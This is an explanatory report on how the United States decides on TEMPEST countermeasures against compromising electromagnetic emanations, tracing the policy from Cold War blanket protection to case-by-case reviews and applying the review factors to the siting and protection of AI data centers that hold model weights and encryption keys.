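# How the United States decides on TEMPEST countermeasures, and what this means for where AI data centers are built

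## What compromising emanations are and why AI data centers raise the question

Compromising emanations are unintended signals from electronic equipment that disclose the data inside it to anyone who intercepts and analyzes them. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study and control of these signals, and military manuals also use the broader term emission security (EMSEC). The U.S. Department of Energy's *Technical Security Program* (2015) lists TEMPEST next to the search for planted surveillance devices. A TEMPEST attacker plants nothing, and may need only a receiver outside the building or a probe on a wire that leaves it.

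Since the early 1990s, US agencies have protected a site against this kind of collection only when a specialist has reviewed it and found enough risk. Companies that build AI data centers now face a similar decision, because they hold things that foreign intelligence services have good reason to want.

### How equipment leaks

A digital chip represents data by switching voltages between two levels. The U.S. Air Force's *Emission Security Countermeasures Reviews* (2001), a manual for staff who assess military sites, explains that each change takes extra energy, some of which leaves the circuit as radio noise. The noise occurs only when the voltage changes, so its pattern follows the data. Larger and faster changes produce stronger noise. (The manual puts some emanations at a thousand times the intended signal, which cannot be right if it refers to power.) Fast changes also spread the noise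 over a wide band, because they contain harmonics, or multiples of the basic frequency, that reach well into the gigahertz range.

Cables leak for a related reason. A changing current produces a changing magnetic field around the wire, and a wire of the right length works as an antenna. To reduce this radiation, high-speed links send each bit as two opposite signals down a pair of conductors, so that the fields cancel. The cancellation is never perfect, and any imbalance leaves a current that flows in the same direction along both conductors and radiates well. Cables are the most common route of leakage, according to *Mitigating Compromising Electromagnetic Emanations in TEMPEST-Compliant Equipment Design*, an engineering review by Talîmbă-Mengu, Stănculescu and colleagues (2025).

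Power supplies are a third source. Modern ones convert electricity by switching it on and off at high speed, which adds noise, and the current they draw rises and falls with the workload of the chips they supply. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) considers using the current drawn by a graphics processor (GPU) to check whether an operator is running the AI job it has declared. A spy with access to that current would start with the same measurement.

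Electromagnetic noise from a device reveals information only to the extent that it tracks the data being processed. Ordinary interference limits were designed to protect radio reception, not to prevent this, and Talîmbă-Mengu and colleagues point out that a device can meet them and still leak. A receiver tuned to a narrow band and synchronized with the equipment's timing can extract a faint but regular signal from much louder noise. Computer screens are the classic target because they redraw the same pixels in the same order many times a second. Researchers have since mounted laboratory attacks on GPUs as well.

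Radiated emanations escape through the air. Conducted emanations escape along metal, and they are harder to track because a building contains so much of it. Telephone lines, power lines and ground wires are the obvious paths. The U.S. Air Force manual adds alarm wiring, sprinkler pipes, air ducts, water pipes and the building's steel frame. It calls metal that runs past the equipment but has no part in the computing a fortuitous conductor. Such a pipe picks up a radiated signal like an antenna and can carry it past a fence or into a neighbor's premises. The remedy is a section of nonconducting material at the boundary, but a hollow pipe can still guide a radio signal along its inside and across the gap, so the manual advises setting the two ends out of line. This matters for a liquid-cooled AI hall because coolant pipes run to every rack.

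Because optical fiber carries no electric current, the manual relaxes several requirements where the lines leaving a site are fiber. It also relaxes them where power lines stay on controlled ground up to a point where the average load exceeds 100,000 volt-amperes and the voltage is at least 10,000 volts. The manual doesn't explain these figures, but presumably one machine's signal is hard to pick out among many unrelated loads. That reasoning applies less clearly to a hall of GPUs, which reaches the load figure within a rack or two but may all be working on one model.

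### Red, black and the decibel

The United States classifies equipment and wiring as red or black according to the data they carry. Red equipment handles protected data in readable form, while black equipment handles protected data only after encryption, if at all. The distinction matters because black wiring usually leaves the building. If a red machine is too close to a black telephone line, the line can pick up the machine's emanations and carry them outside, even if the two were never connected.

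Separation is therefore both physical (distance between red and black) and electrical (a red device connects only to another red device, or to a black one through encryption). In 1995, NSTISSC, the interagency committee that then wrote security rules for sensitive US government systems, issued installation guidance called *NSTISSAM TEMPEST2/95*. *NSTISSAM TEMPEST2/95* presents separation as part of the solution for facilities that already need TEMPEST countermeasures, not as a requirement for every facility.

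The labels come from the handling of classified information, but they are easy to apply to an AI data center. A GPU that holds a model's weights in readable form would be red, and so would the copper links to neighboring GPUs if the weights cross them unencrypted. The fiber that carries encrypted traffic off the site would be black.

Engineers express the loss of a signal in decibels (dB). The number of decibels is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between two powers:

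dB = 10 × log₁₀(P₁ / P₂)

A loss of 20 dB thus means that power falls by a factor of 100, since the base-10 logarithm of 100 is 2. Well away from the source, the strength of a radio field is inversely proportional to distance, and power is proportional to the square of field strength. Moving a receiver ten times farther away therefore reduces the field to one tenth and the power to one hundredth, a loss of 20 dB. The signal loses 20 dB between 10 and 100 meters, and another 20 dB between 100 meters and a kilometer.

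The Air Force standard for a shielded room is 50 dB of attenuation, plus a 10 dB margin for deterioration. Attenuation of 50 dB cuts a signal's power by a factor of 100,000. To get the same reduction from distance alone, a receiver 3 meters away would have to be about 316 times as far away, or roughly 950 meters. Land around a building can therefore substitute for metal shielding, and much of US practice consists of working out when it does.

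The conversion holds for free space, and walls add to the loss. Very near the source (within about half a meter at 100 megahertz), the field can fall faster than the conversion implies. The conversion does not apply to conducted signals, because a pipe or cable guides the energy instead of letting it spread.

### What a state might want from an AI data center

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are the most important thing to protect in an AI data center. A study by the US research organization RAND (2024) focuses on them because they are the product of all the computing power, data and methods that go into training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model cheaply and without the developer's restrictions.

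The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) adds proprietary algorithms and training data. It also points to checkpoints, the portable copies of the model saved during a long training run so that the run can restart after a failure. Customers' data pass through these buildings too. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes systems that fetch company documents and live database records while answering a question.

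Encryption keys may matter most for TEMPEST. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, identifies them as the typical target of side-channel attacks, which infer a secret from physical by-products such as power use or radio emission. IAPS considers today's AI hardware poorly defended against these attacks, but outside researchers can hardly check because the chip designs are proprietary.

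Encryption keys are easier to steal through emanations than frontier model weights because they are far smaller. Frontier weights run to terabytes. If an eavesdropper recovered a thousand bits a second, a figure chosen only for illustration, one terabyte would take about 250 years, while a 256-bit key would take a quarter of a second. Even at a million bits a second, the terabyte would take three months of unbroken, error-free reception. A key is of no use without the encrypted file it opens, so the eavesdropper would also have to obtain that file, for example by copying it over the network or stealing a disk. Training methods fall somewhere in between. RAND notes that a model's architecture is far smaller than its weights and much easier to smuggle out, but it would be simpler for an engineer to memorize it than for an eavesdropper to recover it with a radio receiver.

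RAND includes TEMPEST among 38 ways of stealing weights, and the experts it interviewed disagreed about side-channel attacks more than about most other methods. How seriously a company should take the threat depends largely on whom it wants to keep out. RAND's scale of security levels runs from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND first recommends protection against emanations at SL4, where weight storage should be protected against the simplest TEMPEST attacks. At SL5, it recommends advanced measures against side channels, such as injected noise, along with a completely isolated network and safeguards equivalent to those for the most sensitive classified intelligence.

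In mid-2024 RAND judged that SL5 was out of reach and that achieving it would probably take help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart et al., 2026) provides a first draft of controls for that level.

Commercial standards give operators little guidance on emanations. The Foundation for American Innovation found that they rarely recommend sufficient emanation controls outside classified settings. The NIST draft covers the computing environment but leaves the site perimeter and the building to a separate effort. The government's own method is therefore the obvious alternative, even though the government designed it for embassies, bases and defense contractors.

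### Who controls the ground

Identical racks can pose different TEMPEST problems depending on their surroundings. On a campus it owns in the United States, an AI company can fence the land, keep strangers' vehicles away from the data halls and search anything suspicious. Its control ends at the property line, which may be a kilometer from the nearest GPU or just across a parking lot.

In a colocation building, several companies rent space for their servers. A tenant may control a single hall, or only a locked cage. Someone else owns the equipment on the other side of the partition, and the landlord runs the power and cooling that serve both. The neighboring equipment is so close that distance gives little protection against compromising emanations, and shared metal, such as power wiring and cooling pipes, may add considerably to the risk by carrying signals out of the tenant's space.

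The police, courts and intelligence services around a campus abroad answer to another government, even if the campus has as much land as any in the United States and a better fence. RAND warns that organizations will find it significantly harder to secure model weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. IAPS expects energy and permitting constraints to push many AI data centers outside the West, where it considers them especially vulnerable.

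US policy takes account of such differences by considering how much space the owner controls, who is nearby and which country the site is in. All three factors appear in NSTISSC's *TEMPEST Countermeasures for Facilities* (1993), the instruction that set out the site-by-site method. It requires a government specialist to determine the inspectable space, which is the area where interception is impractical or where someone has legal authority to find and remove an interceptor. The specialist must also consider how close the site is to the establishments of countries that could pose a technical threat. Outside the United States, the instruction divides locations into high, medium and low threat environments. Other factors also matter, including how sensitive the data is and how much the particular equipment leaks, but the first three are the ones a company settles when it chooses a site.

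Cost is the reason the question matters. According to the U.S. Air Force manual, TEMPEST-certified equipment costs two to five times as much as the ordinary product, and shielding is also very expensive. Few developers would pay that much more for a hundred thousand GPUs if fencing off a larger area or building in a different country would be enough.

### The public record

Much of this policy is classified. The National Security Agency (NSA) released the 1993 instruction only in redacted form, and the redactions cover the passages a site planner would most want to read. Only a few words of the definitions of the three threat environments are legible. Cryptome (1999), a website that publishes government documents, requested 22 TEMPEST papers from the NSA in 1998 and at first received parts of two. One was a 172-page test standard with about half of its text removed. After an appeal, the NSA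 released three documents in full and five in part, including the 1993 instruction.

Service manuals fill some of the gaps. The 2001 Air Force manual is unclassified and has 188 pages of distances, exceptions and worked procedures, but the companion volume that explains how to assess the threat is secret. Figures in the older documents may also have changed. STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026), a checklist entry for military systems, cites a national policy and an instruction of 2004, both since amended, that replaced the 1993 versions. The public can therefore reconstruct how the decision works and which facts it depends on, but not the current thresholds or country ratings.

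## How US policy moved from blanket protection to case-by-case review

Engineers at Bell Telephone discovered compromising emanations by accident during the Second World War. An encryption machine that Bell supplied to the US military produced a spike on an oscilloscope across the laboratory each time it advanced, and the engineers found they could read the message from the spikes. The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could do this in the field, but Bell's engineers persuaded it with a test that Boak (1973) describes in a lecture for NSA staff. They recorded signals for about an hour in a building about 80 feet from a Signal Corps code room in New York, and a few hours later they had about 75 percent of the text.

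Bell then built a shielded and filtered version of the machine. The Signal Corps turned it down because it would have had to recall every machine from the field for rebuilding. Later arguments about TEMPEST were similar. Testers could show that equipment leaked but could seldom show that anyone was listening, and protection was expensive and awkward.

### The Cold War rules

A national directive of January 16, 1981, required federal agencies to protect classified information against compromising emanations. Two Secret instructions later supplied the procedures. NACSI 5004, of January 1984, covered facilities inside the United States, and NACSI 5005, of January 1985, covered those outside it. Steve Blasingame (1994) lists both in a bibliography for an internet mailing list. The use of separate instructions suggests that location already mattered a good deal.

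NACSI 5004 gave agencies a procedure for deciding which countermeasures a facility needed, so the case-by-case approach formally dates from at least 1984. Blanket protection continued mainly in the military services, which kept following their own older, stricter rules.

Vulnerabilities "remain easier to define than threat", according to *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1981). Testers could hand a skeptical administrator a photocopy of his own computer display, captured in real time from hundreds of yards away, but they had no comparable evidence to show whether a foreign service was doing the same. Boak adds that such demonstrations soon lost their effect, and that official interest in TEMPEST fluctuated.

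By late 1984 the cost of TEMPEST protection had alarmed the Pentagon. According to a Department of Defense memorandum of December 3, 1984, *TEMPEST Countermeasures Applied to Industry*, protection at contractors' plants often went far beyond national policy. It ruled out countermeasures for Confidential information, the lowest level of classification, and allowed them for Secret information, the next level, only when there was a "clear and compelling requirement." An accredited TEMPEST authority also had to find them necessary under NACSI 5004. A second memorandum extended the policy to the military services in May 1985.

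### The 1986 audit

The best public evidence of what the military services did in practice is *DOD TEMPEST Protection* (1986), an audit by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, then called the General Accounting Office. Auditors visited 23 Defense Department sites and 23 contractor facilities in 12 states and the District of Columbia. They excluded overseas sites and sensitive compartmented information, a restricted category of intelligence. Because they chose sites partly for known TEMPEST activity and partly in response to industry complaints, the audit is good evidence of what went wrong at domestic sites, but not of how often problems occurred.

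Two of the ten Air Force TEMPEST officers the auditors visited had not obtained NACSI 5004 more than a year after its release. Four others had it but still applied older, stricter guidance. Neither the Navy nor the Army had given the instruction to its field commands. One Army officer accused another command of trying to keep field staff from learning about it. The officer reported in April 1985 that field staff were using it anyway and called it "an excellent money-saving document".

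At four Air Force locations, officers required TEMPEST-approved equipment for all classified data processing without first finding out whether the site needed it. The Air Force thought this protection added about 25 percent to the price of equipment, while industry sources said it could more than double the price. TEMPEST had no budget line of its own, so nobody knew how much was spent on it in total. A Defense Department commission estimated in November 1985 that the spending was hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

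Evaluations saved money when they were done. One contractor dropped plans for two shielded enclosures and saved an estimated $800,000. Another contractor objected when an Air Force program office told it to build a shielded enclosure. An evaluation then found that measures costing about $90,000, less than a fifth of the original estimate, would be enough. GAO chose these examples to make a point, so they don't show what a typical evaluation would save.

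Skipping the evaluation could also leave classified work unprotected. An earlier Air Force audit of 214 contractor systems found that most were processing classified information without the required TEMPEST inspections. GAO itself found a Navy command that considered countermeasures necessary for its own work but did not require them of a nearby contractor handling similar information.

That command had assumed that the Defense Investigative Service (DIS), which inspected contractors' security, would handle this. DIS officials told the auditors that most of their inspectors lacked the expertise. Inspectors often checked only that a contractor had written a TEMPEST plan, and DIS had no power to disapprove an inadequate system. Two contractors had installed nothing because they thought the government should pay. One of them later hired a commercial evaluator, who recommended changes to bring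 its facility into compliance, so private TEMPEST reviews have existed for at least forty years.

GAO recommended that the Defense Department promptly implement the new policy, require an evaluation before any countermeasures, and consider making one body, perhaps DIS, responsible for industry. The department responded nearly four years later with Directive C-5200.19 of February 23, 1990. GAO recorded that the directive provided for evaluations before countermeasures, subject to a dollar threshold. The department rejected DIS as the single responsible body but told its director to monitor the industrial program. Requirements could still differ between parts of the department.

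The audit examined whether agencies followed the policy. According to *Background on TEMPEST*, a Congressional Research Service memorandum (Jaikaran and Benson, 2026), it does not appear to have examined whether the countermeasures worked, and GAO has not reviewed any agency's TEMPEST program since.

### The Inspector General and the 1993 policy

In 1991, a year after the Pentagon's directive, the CIA's Inspector General called for a review of domestic TEMPEST requirements based on the actual threat. The public account comes from the chapter *Physical, Technical, and Procedural Security* in the February 1994 report of the Joint Security Commission, a government panel. According to the commission, the outcome suggested that agencies had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a vulnerability with a very low probability of exploitation. The commission didn't say over how many years they had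 spent the money, or how anyone arrived at the probability. It credited the Inspector General with prompting the intelligence agencies to cut back their domestic requirements.

On November 29, 1993, the government issued a new national policy, NSTISSP 300, along with an instruction for site-by-site reviews, NSTISSI 7000. The instruction applied to all federal departments and their contractors, and a specialist called a Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority (CTTA) had to conduct or validate each countermeasure review. Under the instruction, a site that needed a review did not necessarily need protection.

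Parts of this were older than 1993. NSTISSC's instruction replaced one from October 1988 with the same number, and its ratings of the threat in different places followed an earlier version dated June 1991. In the early 1990s, however, review by a specialist became the normal way for civilian and intelligence agencies, as well as the military, to decide on countermeasures.

### The Joint Security Commission's case against domestic protection

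The Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence set up the Joint Security Commission in 1993 to make security simpler, more uniform and cheaper. Its members included a former deputy director of the NSA, a former head of CIA operations and the security director of Grumman, an aerospace contractor. Its report, *Redefining Security* (1994), argues that Cold War planners had too often assumed an all-knowing enemy and tried to remove every risk. It proposes weighing the likely loss against the cost of preventing it, which it calls risk management.

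The Commission used TEMPEST as one of its prime examples of excess. The general manager of a large aerospace company told it about a renovation in which two special access programs, secret projects with their own strict access rules, required both TEMPEST protection and complete separation from each other. The cost rose from $1.5 million to $3 million. The Commission remarked that the money went to stop two US programs from detecting each other's emanations. The separation presumably accounted for part of the increase, so the example doesn't show what TEMPEST protection alone cost.

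In Recommendation 47, the Commission said agencies should not use TEMPEST countermeasures inside the United States "except in response to specific threat data", and then only with the approval of the most senior official in the department or agency. This went further than the policy issued three months earlier, under which a CTTA made a recommendation and someone designated by the agency head made the decision. The Commission worried that CTTAs would reach inconsistent results because that policy set no standard for judging a facility. The Commission still favored spot checks in the United States and an active program abroad.

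The Commission reported that many agencies were already waiving protection at home. They reasoned that a foreign government would be unlikely to risk such an operation in a place it did not control, and that the collector would need considerable expertise and time and a position close to the target. Other agencies kept their protection because they believed that it discouraged attempts and that advances in technology would make equipment more vulnerable. The Commission sided with the first group and called the domestic threat minimal.

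### Does finding no cases show that none occurred?

The Commission's conclusion relies on the lack of known cases in the United States. How much this proves depends on how likely a case was to be discovered. TEMPEST collection is passive, so the target's equipment works normally and nothing is missing afterward.

Boak's lecture describes two suspicious finds from the 1960s. In 1962, an officer at a small US intelligence post in Japan was making a required inspection of the area within 200 feet when he saw an antenna hidden under the eaves of a carport at a government hospital across the street. Counterintelligence staff tried to watch the carport that night, but the antenna was gone by the next day. In 1964, a large metal grid was found along with more than 40 microphones in the US embassy in Moscow. The grid was in the concrete ceiling above the communications area and had a wire leading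 away from it. Both finds came from physical inspections, but a receiver inside a rented office would have been much harder to find. Boak does not report what, if anything, the equipment had collected in either case.

The Commission also cited a classified study of bug sweeps, which had found few devices in the United States over 40 years. This is reasonable evidence about hidden microphones but weaker evidence about TEMPEST, because a sweep of a building won't find a receiver across the road.

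A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks, that a foreign service has run such an operation, and let *d* be the probability that investigators would have discovered it. After they find nothing, the probability that an operation took place is:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 20 percent. Finding nothing lowers the probability to about 2 percent if investigators would catch nine in ten operations, but only to about 18 percent if they would catch one in ten.

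Investigators do have other sources. Boak mentions that defectors gave some insight into Soviet bloc operations, and a service that ran TEMPEST collection for decades would have employed people who knew about it. But Boak also says that around 1971 the NSA's "essential ignorance" about foreign signals intelligence operations against the United States was becoming an embarrassment. The Commission wrote more than twenty years later and had access to classified information, so it may have had better evidence than it could publish. Still, the public evidence does not justify going from a "minimal" domestic threat to "the absence of a domestic threat", as its chapter does within a few paragraphs.

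A better argument for the Commission's position is that spies had easier options. Its chairman, Jeffrey Smith, made this argument at a March 1994 hearing, recorded in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Joint Security Commission* (1995). Days earlier, Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow, had been arrested. Smith said that the government was spending far too much on threats for which it had almost no evidence and too little on the employee who walks out with documents in a briefcase. A service with a source like Ames has little reason to set up an antenna outside the building. Jaikaran and Benson similarly argue that ordinary cyberattacks are now so successful that spies need indirect methods only in the most unusual circumstances.

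This argument doesn't depend on anyone having detected TEMPEST collection, but it does assume that attackers have other ways to get the information. If an AI developer isolates its network, vets its staff and searches everyone at the door, emanations become relatively more attractive to attackers. Most companies should take those other measures first, but the Commission's reasoning is less reassuring for a company aiming at SL5.

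The practical obstacles vary with the target. Boak says that, with the equipment of that time, radiated signals could travel half a mile or more and conducted ones a mile or more. Screens were captured in real time, so some targets needed very little collection time. Jaikaran and Benson note that receiving equipment is now easy to buy, but that less is known about the skill an attack takes or how well laboratory results carry over to real sites. Expertise may therefore still be a serious barrier.

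The agencies that kept their protection also had trouble supporting their case, because deterrence is as hard to test as the threat. If protected sites report no attacks, the protection may have deterred spies, or no one may have been trying to spy on them. If protection had been deterring collection, collection should have risen against the sites that lost protection in the early 1990s, but investigators can't detect such an increase if they can't detect the collection.

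Their prediction about technology has been only partly right. Software-defined radios have made it easier to capture and process faint signals, and academic researchers have published attacks on keyboards, televisions and video cables. But Jaikaran and Benson point out that large data centers often stand at a distance from their neighbors and run many machines at once, which helps to mask the signal from any one of them. Uncertainty about future attacks is a good reason to repeat reviews, but it justifies spending money now only where adding protection later would cost much more, as it may with shielding inside a building's walls.

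Overall, the Commission was right that shielding every domestic site would waste money. The weak point of Recommendation 47 is its trigger, because specific threat data is exactly what passive collection seldom produces. A private company is in a worse position still, since it normally has no access to the classified reporting that might contain such data. (The draft SL5 standard for AI developers avoids the difficulty by setting a uniform requirement.)

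### The rules since 1994

The services adopted the Commission's general philosophy more readily than its exact recommendation. The U.S. Air Force's *Emission Security* (1998), an instruction to its units and to contractors working as part of the service, says that earlier changes had required measures "far beyond the needs of the average user". It calls for protection proportionate to the threat of exploitation, at the lowest possible cost or none. But it also tells units to assess every system that will process classified information, even if no specific threat has been reported, and a CTTA, rather than the head of the department, validates the countermeasures.

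CNSSP 300 replaced the 1993 policy in April 2004, and CNSSI 7000 replaced the 1993 instruction that May. The new documents keep the old numbers but carry the initials of the Committee on National Security Systems, which succeeded NSTISSC. CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), a guide to the rules that apply to US military systems, still included CNSSP 300 in November 2025.

The Defense Department's security checklist of June 17, 2026, which STIG Viewer reproduces, is the most recent public statement of how the department applies these documents. Inspectors must first establish where a site is and what level of classified information it processes. TEMPEST considerations apply to all locations outside the continental United States and to "select" locations within it, but the checklist does not identify the select locations. Where the considerations apply, inspectors ask for the site's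 TEMPEST assessment and check that a CTTA carried it out and that the site has put any required countermeasures in place.

The checklist covers only the Defense Department. In a January 2026 memorandum, Jaikaran and Benson said they could find no public information about uniform TEMPEST policies across the federal government. Senator Ron Wyden (2026) and Representative Shontel Brown sent the memorandum to GAO in March and asked for a new investigation, this time into how effective the government's efforts are and how large the threat to private companies is.

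The checklist divides locations slightly differently from the 1993 instruction. The instruction separated the United States and its possessions from everywhere else, while the checklist uses the word "continental", which normally excludes Hawaii and Alaska. Read literally, the checklist makes TEMPEST a consideration at every classified military site in Honolulu, but only at selected ones in Virginia.

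## How a countermeasure review works

A countermeasure review is a technical evaluation of one facility. It determines how the equipment there could leak signals, how much controlled space is needed to contain them, and which countermeasures would work most cheaply. A 2005 U.S. Air Force instruction distinguishes the review from an assessment, a shorter desktop analysis that determines only whether a review is necessary. The process can therefore end after the assessment if no review is needed, or after the review if no countermeasures are needed.

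The 2005 instruction tells units to ask for an assessment before they choose a building or room, start the design or buy computers. The order matters because reviewers can recommend filters or a different floor plan for an existing building, but they can't change its distance from its neighbors.

### The Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority

Under NSTISSC's 1993 instruction, a CTTA must be a US government employee whom a department or agency has appointed to the role. Candidates need three continuous years of technical experience with TEMPEST, including at least one year spent evaluating working facilities and recommending countermeasures. They must also complete training on the technical threat, a course on applying countermeasures, and further technical training. An agency head can waive only the further technical training, and only after consulting the director of the NSA.

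The CTTA determines the inspectable space and conducts or validates every required review. At an Air Force base, for example, the information assurance office, which handles computer security, normally draws the map and writes the review, and the CTTA checks both. An AI company with no classified contract could hire a private consultant to do similar work, but the consultant could not complete the review.

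Formally, the CTTA only recommends countermeasures. But an Air Force base cannot buy shielding or TEMPEST-certified equipment until the CTTA has validated the request, which gives the CTTA more power in practice, mainly to block spending.

*Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Special Access Program Facilities (SAPF)* (Lynch and Heup, 2024), a briefing for the Navy's construction command, describes a further safeguard. The CTTA works for neither the construction agency nor the builder and is not paid from the project's budget. The Defense Intelligence Agency certifies the CTTAs who review Navy SCIFs, the rooms or buildings approved for sensitive compartmented information. The NSA certifies those who review the Navy's special access facilities.

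CTTAs may also be scarce. A consultant at Adamo Security reports having dealt directly with only one in hundreds of SCIF projects. This is one firm's experience, and the consultant says the lack of direct contact is partly deliberate.

### Why a required review may end with no countermeasures

A site that needs a review may not need protection. The facts that trigger a review, such as the level of classification and the country's threat rating, don't establish how far the site's signals travel or who could receive them.

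When a CTTA finds a need, the 1993 instruction calls for the most cost-effective countermeasure that will contain the emanations within the inspectable space. Signals may therefore leak from the equipment, and even leave the building, as long as nobody can practically intercept them outside the area the owner controls. Moving a fence outward or placing a rack farther inside the building can work as well as lining a wall with metal.

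### The six factors at an AI site

Annex B of the 1993 instruction lists six factors that every review must consider. NSTISSC had in mind offices that handle documents and messages, so some of the factors need to be reinterpreted for a data center full of GPUs. The right-hand column below gives proposed reinterpretations.

| Factor | What the CTTA considers | Evidence an AI site could offer |
|---|---|---|
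| Location | Where the systems are, and how close they are to establishments of countries that could pose a technical threat | A scale map showing the distance from each hall to the boundary, with the names and owners of neighboring premises |
| Volume | The amount and share of information at each level of classification, counted in pages, messages or screens | The number of racks that hold readable weights or keys, and the hours they run |
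| Sensitivity | How sensitive the information is, as a guide to whether an adversary would target the site | A list of which models run in which hall, how capable they are and whether their weights are already public |
| Perishability | Whether the information has long-term or short-term value | The planned service life of each model, and how long the company keeps checkpoints and encrypted copies |
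| Physical control | Guards, badges, alarms, parking, supervision of cleaners and repair crews, and authority to search or remove people | Guard schedules, visitor logs, maintenance contracts and the terms of the deed or lease |
| Equipment profile | Known or typical emanations of each device, and any tests done on site | Laboratory tests of a working rack, and measurements outside the hall |

The government already has a detailed form for location and physical control, the *SCIF TEMPEST Checklist* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Applicants give the distance in meters to the boundary in each compass direction. They also report any area within 100 meters that foreign nationals occupy or foreign companies control and that the site's own staff cannot readily enter. They must trace every cable, pipe and air duct that leaves the protected area, and say whether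 the electricity comes from the host nation or from a generator under US control.

The form groups a campus "solely controlled by your company with a 24 hour guard force" with military bases. An AI company that owns its campus could answer most of the questions from its construction drawings. A colocation tenant would need the landlord's help, because the questions cover who occupies the rest of the floor and the floors above and below.

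Sensitivity is harder to document because government reviewers start from a classification label, and commercial model weights have none. A company would have to rank its own assets. The U.S. Department of Energy's 2015 order is a partial precedent. It requires contractors that hold only sensitive unclassified information to maintain a graded risk assessment covering TEMPEST and other technical threats.

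A high volume of data can be a reason for more protection or for less. The Air Force accepts an extremely low volume of classified information as a reason to waive a countermeasure, so more information normally means more protection. A GPU hall moves an enormous amount of data, but much of it is the same weights, read repeatedly. The size of the weights makes them slow to steal, but the repetition could help an eavesdropper. A receiver that can line up and average 1,000 identical copies of a signal improves the signal's power relative to random noise by a factor of 1,000, or 30 dB. In free space, this is equivalent to moving the antenna about 32 times closer. The real gain would be smaller because GPUs combine the weights with different inputs each time, so the copies are not identical. Even so, a reviewer would learn more from how often the same values cross the same wire than from the total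 number of terabytes moved.

Perishability was meant to separate strategic information, which stays valuable for a long time, from tactical information, which doesn't. The 2001 U.S. Air Force manual calls for a more conservative choice of countermeasures when the value is long-term. A model that stays in service for months falls between the two. It helps to compare that time with how long an eavesdropper would need to steal the weights. At a million bits a second, an eavesdropper would have less than half of a one-terabyte model after six weeks. But the weights still have value after the company retires the model, because a thief can run them and the company may have built its next model on top of them.

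Even if an operator changes encryption keys every day, an old key can still open any file that someone copied while the key was in use, so the key stays sensitive for as long as the file does. A cautious reviewer would treat both weights and keys as long-term information unless the company could show otherwise.

The last factor, the equipment profile, may be the easiest to improve. If a device has no rating, the Air Force manual allows an average for similar equipment. If there is no average either, it assigns the device to "All Other RED Equipment", which belongs to the leakiest of its three classes. A company with no test results for its GPU racks would probably end up there. For that class, the manual warns of possible "serious TEMPEST hazards" wherever the inspectable space extends less than 100 meters, and refers the case to the CTTA. Testing a single rack might therefore make much of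 the shielding unnecessary, but the company would have to test again with each new generation of GPUs.

### From request to certification

The Air Force manual is the most detailed public account of a review. A unit that plans to process classified information contacts the base's IA office, which makes the assessment using criteria from the secret companion volume. If the assessment shows a need, the office carries out up to three reviews. The first covers the computers, the second covers radios and other communications equipment near them, and the third covers encryption devices. The office does each review independently because signals escape from each kind of equipment in different ways. At an AI campus, the second review would cover the guards' radios and any cellular repeaters, and the third would cover the encryptors on the outgoing fiber.

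The computer review assumes ordinary commercial equipment, since TEMPEST-certified equipment is itself a countermeasure. The IA office maps the inspectable space and looks up the equipment's rating. A table with three grades of space and three of equipment then gives the office one of nine lists of countermeasures, some required and some optional. The office records an estimated cost for each countermeasure it selects. According to the 2005 instruction, the estimates should include only the extra expense, not anything good engineering would require anyway. The office then judges whether the whole package is reasonable, practical and cost-effective.

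Every review goes to the CTTA for validation. Work can sometimes start before the CTTA responds, but not if the site handles sensitive compartmented or special access information, the plan includes shielding or certified equipment, or the countermeasures cost more than $1,000 in total. Almost any change to a data center would cost more than that.

Shielding and certified equipment also require a separate justification. The IA office can submit either a cost analysis showing that they are cheaper than all the other required countermeasures combined, or a feasibility study showing that the inspectable space is too small to contain the signals, that the unit can't enlarge it, and that no suitable equipment with lower emanations is available. An AI company following the same rule would consider its land and layout first, then equipment with lower emanations, and then shielding.

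Once the CTTA agrees, the unit installs the countermeasures and the IA office inspects them. The unit must correct any faults or obtain a waiver before the office certifies the system. The process produces a map of the inspectable space, a form recording the requirements and their cost, an inspection report and a certification memorandum. The form is classified, so the memorandum identifies it only by a tracking number. Under the 1993 instruction, the CTTA also keeps a record of every review, including the recommendations and estimated costs.

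After certification, the IA office checks each year that the equipment, location and level of classification are still the same. It reassesses the system at least every three years, and sooner if the threat or the classification changes. If the inspectable space grows or shrinks, the office must redo all the computer reviews that relied on it. An AI company that sold a strip of land beside a data hall would therefore need new reviews, even if its GPUs had not changed.

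A repeat review can also reduce protection. If it finds that a site no longer needs TEMPEST-certified equipment, the manual lets the unit stop paying for the special parts and technicians that keep the equipment certified.

### Leaving out a countermeasure

A reviewer can omit even a required countermeasure, and the manual tells them to "look for a reason not to select" it. Possible reasons include the cost to the adversary, the adversary's objectives and access to the system, the risk of discovery, and the effect on the unit's own work. The reviewer must explain in writing why each omitted countermeasure is unnecessary. Adding an optional one also requires a written explanation, which must identify a threat, so a reviewer can't add countermeasures just to be safe.

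Suppose a list requires a nonconducting section in any metal pipe that leaves the computer room. On a large AI campus, the coolant pipes might run only to chillers well inside the fence and never reach uncontrolled ground. A reviewer could deselect the countermeasure and record that reason. The site would not need a waiver because, in the manual's terms, it would already have met the requirement for protection.

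A waiver is for a site that needs a countermeasure but does not have it. Under the 2005 instruction, a temporary waiver lasts a year and lets the unit operate while it fixes the problem. The unit can renew the waiver twice, but only if it is actively working on the fix, and after three years the system loses its interim approval to operate. For most computer countermeasures, the official who approves the system for use can grant a temporary waiver.

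Only a CTTA can grant a permanent waiver. The grounds include a very low volume of classified information, a low level of classification, disproportionate cost, and requirements on the list that are impossible to meet. A permanent waiver has no expiration date, but it lapses if the conditions that justified it change, for example when the unit moves the equipment.

### Who accepts the remaining risk?

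This flexibility is hard to reconcile with the manual's statement that "no further risk for EMSEC can be accepted". The manual's stated reason is that national authorities had already decided how much risk to accept when they set the minimum requirements.

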